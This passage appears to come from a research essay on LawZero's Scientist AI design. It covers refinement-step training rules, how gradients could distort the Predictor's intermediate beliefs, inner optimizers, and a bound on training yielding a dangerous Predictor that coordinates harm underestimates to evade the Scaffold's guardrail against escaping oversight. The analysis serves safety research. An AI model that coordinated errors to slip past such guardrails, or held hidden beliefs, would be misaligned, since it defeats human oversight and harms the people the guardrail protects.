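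LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a stricter rule. It says the training signal must be "myopic", meaning that it concerns only an accurate prediction for the given query. But all the refinement steps in a run serve the same query, so this rule would require local training only if each step counted as a separate query. Similarly, the 2025 proposal forbids memory between queries but allows recurrence within one, as long as the system resets it at the start of the next.

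No published rule seems to require local training of refinement steps in the Scientist AI. The publications on LawZero's *Research* page don't appear to address the question, although LawZero has promised further posts on the Explainer and the safety bound.

It may also be unclear whether an intermediate value is an estimate at all. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that a program that rates chess moves can become a chess-playing agent if people treat its outputs as moves. Similarly, a candidate of 60% could be an estimate or just a useful starting point for the next step. How a step was trained is a better clue than what its output is called, because a step with its own target from data learns to estimate, while a step that gets credit only for the final answer learns to output whatever leads to that answer.

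The split between past and future suggests what a rule for refinement steps could look like. If y(t) is the candidate after step t, the objective would be

J_1(y(1); sg(y(0))) + J_2(y(2); sg(y(1))) + ...

where no target contains an estimate from a later step. Such a rule would conflict with some ways of training GFlowNets, in which early choices have to learn from later flow estimates.

### The Explainer

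The Explainer is the part of the published design closest to refinement over several steps. Given a question, it proposes latent statements, whose truth the data don't directly reveal, and it can arrange them in a chain or graph. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system samples truth values accordingly and averages the resulting answers. If the dataset records someone's claim that a drug works, the Explainer must include the statement that the drug works. Bengio explains that this forces the model to estimate whether the claim is true, not just whether someone made it.

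With one latent statement z, the answer to a question y is

Q(y) = Q(z) Q(y|z) + Q(not z) Q(y|not z)

Let z be the claim that a drug works and y the claim that a patient will recover. The correct values are Q(z) = 0.5, Q(y|z) = 0.9 and Q(y|not z) = 0.1, so the correct answer is Q(y) = 0.5. If the Predictor wrongly puts Q(y|z) at 0.6, the answer falls to 0.35. The gradient from the final answer can reduce this error by correcting Q(y|z), but it can also do so by raising Q(z). At Q(z) = 0.8 the answer is 0.5 again, but the Predictor is now too confident that the drug works.

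This is much like landscape shaping, because training favours a false intermediate value for its effect on the next step. A stop-gradient on Q(z) would prevent the distortion, but the data contain no direct target for Q(z). Bengio and colleagues want latent statements to send gradients to the Predictor because most claims in human writing have no verified answer to learn from. Blocking all these gradients would leave the Predictor untrained on such claims, just as a stop-gradient between steps prevents a network from learning what to store for later steps.

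A stop-gradient on the sampled truth values might not block credit assignment, because the final error could still reach Q(z) through the probability of the sample, as in trajectory balance.

The 2026 paper relies instead on each latent statement having to explain many observations, including measurements, paraphrases and contradictory claims. In the drug example, suppose ten other observations each have a probability of 0.7 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and each has a probability of 0.5 in the data. With squared-error losses and Q(y|z) still wrong at 0.6, the best value of Q(z) is now 0.54 rather than 0.8. The objective also penalizes probabilities that contradict each other, and when J is zero, every statement that people can query has the correct probability. Distortion is therefore most likely in a partly trained network, for statements that few other observations depend on.

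The choice of statements could also bias the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator, argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. They compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover in mathematics and the Predictor to a trusted verifier. Their argument holds if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, because the formula for Q(y) then gives the same answer whichever statement the Explainer picks.

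An approximate Predictor might give an answer a probability of 50% when it reasons through one statement and 80% when it reasons through another. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty. If reducing uncertainty means moving the probability closer to 0 or 100%, training would favour the second statement even when 50% is correct. A stop-gradient wouldn't prevent this, because the reward reaches the Explainer without a gradient through the Predictor. Scoring explanations by how accurate the resulting answers are on questions with known outcomes would be safer.

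The Explainer's steps consist of statements that people can read and query, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that a network could also hold beliefs in a form that never appears in an explanation. A landscape over hidden states would be an example, and the Explainer offers little protection against shaping that landscape.

### The inner-optimizer objection

Training might also produce an inner optimizer, a search process hidden in the network's weights that pursues a goal nobody chose. No rule about training signals can completely exclude this, because a dangerous network could also arise by chance.

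Bengio and colleagues respond that such networks are rare. Their argument starts with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. The Scaffold withholds any answer that the Predictor predicts would make this event much more likely. To cause the event anyway, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm on many questions in a coordinated way. The Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering.

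The argument then groups all possible Predictors into bands with similar values of J and defines two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most

C_bad × R_shell

For example, if at most one Predictor in 10¹² is dangerous before training, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in 10⁹. The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends on whether the initial fraction and the multiplier are both really small.

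In the paper's illustration of R_shell, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm requires it to miss 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 misses any given reply, and the misses are independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors miss all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the fraction could be as large as one in 100 if a single error, such as underestimating harms that build up slowly, caused every miss. They also acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors that would make them dangerous barely affect the loss.

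C_bad is plausibly small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. But nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The bound also measures danger by the posterior P, which can underestimate a hazard that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agentic systems built on top of the Predictor.

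A simpler result in the 2026 paper doesn't depend on C_bad. As computing power grows, Q approaches P, and the deployed system becomes as safe as a guardrail based on P. However, this result doesn't cover a network whose training stops early, which is where landscape shaping is most likely to remain.

Landscape shaping alone doesn't make a Predictor dangerous in the paper's sense, because a Predictor with a shaped landscape can still give accurate answers. The path of the training gradient can't change R_shell for a given architecture, because R_shell describes networks before training. The gradient path could change C_bad if learning to influence later steps also made coordinated errors more common. There appears to be no evidence either way.

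Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether, within a loss band, information available to the optimizer, such as the size of the gradients, predicts a measurable stand-in for danger. Researchers could adapt this test to compare networks trained with and without a gradient between refinement steps. At equal loss, they would count how often each kind of network underestimates harm on many related questions at once. If the networks with the gradient did so more often, the Scientist AI would need a rule for its internal steps as well as for its released predictions.
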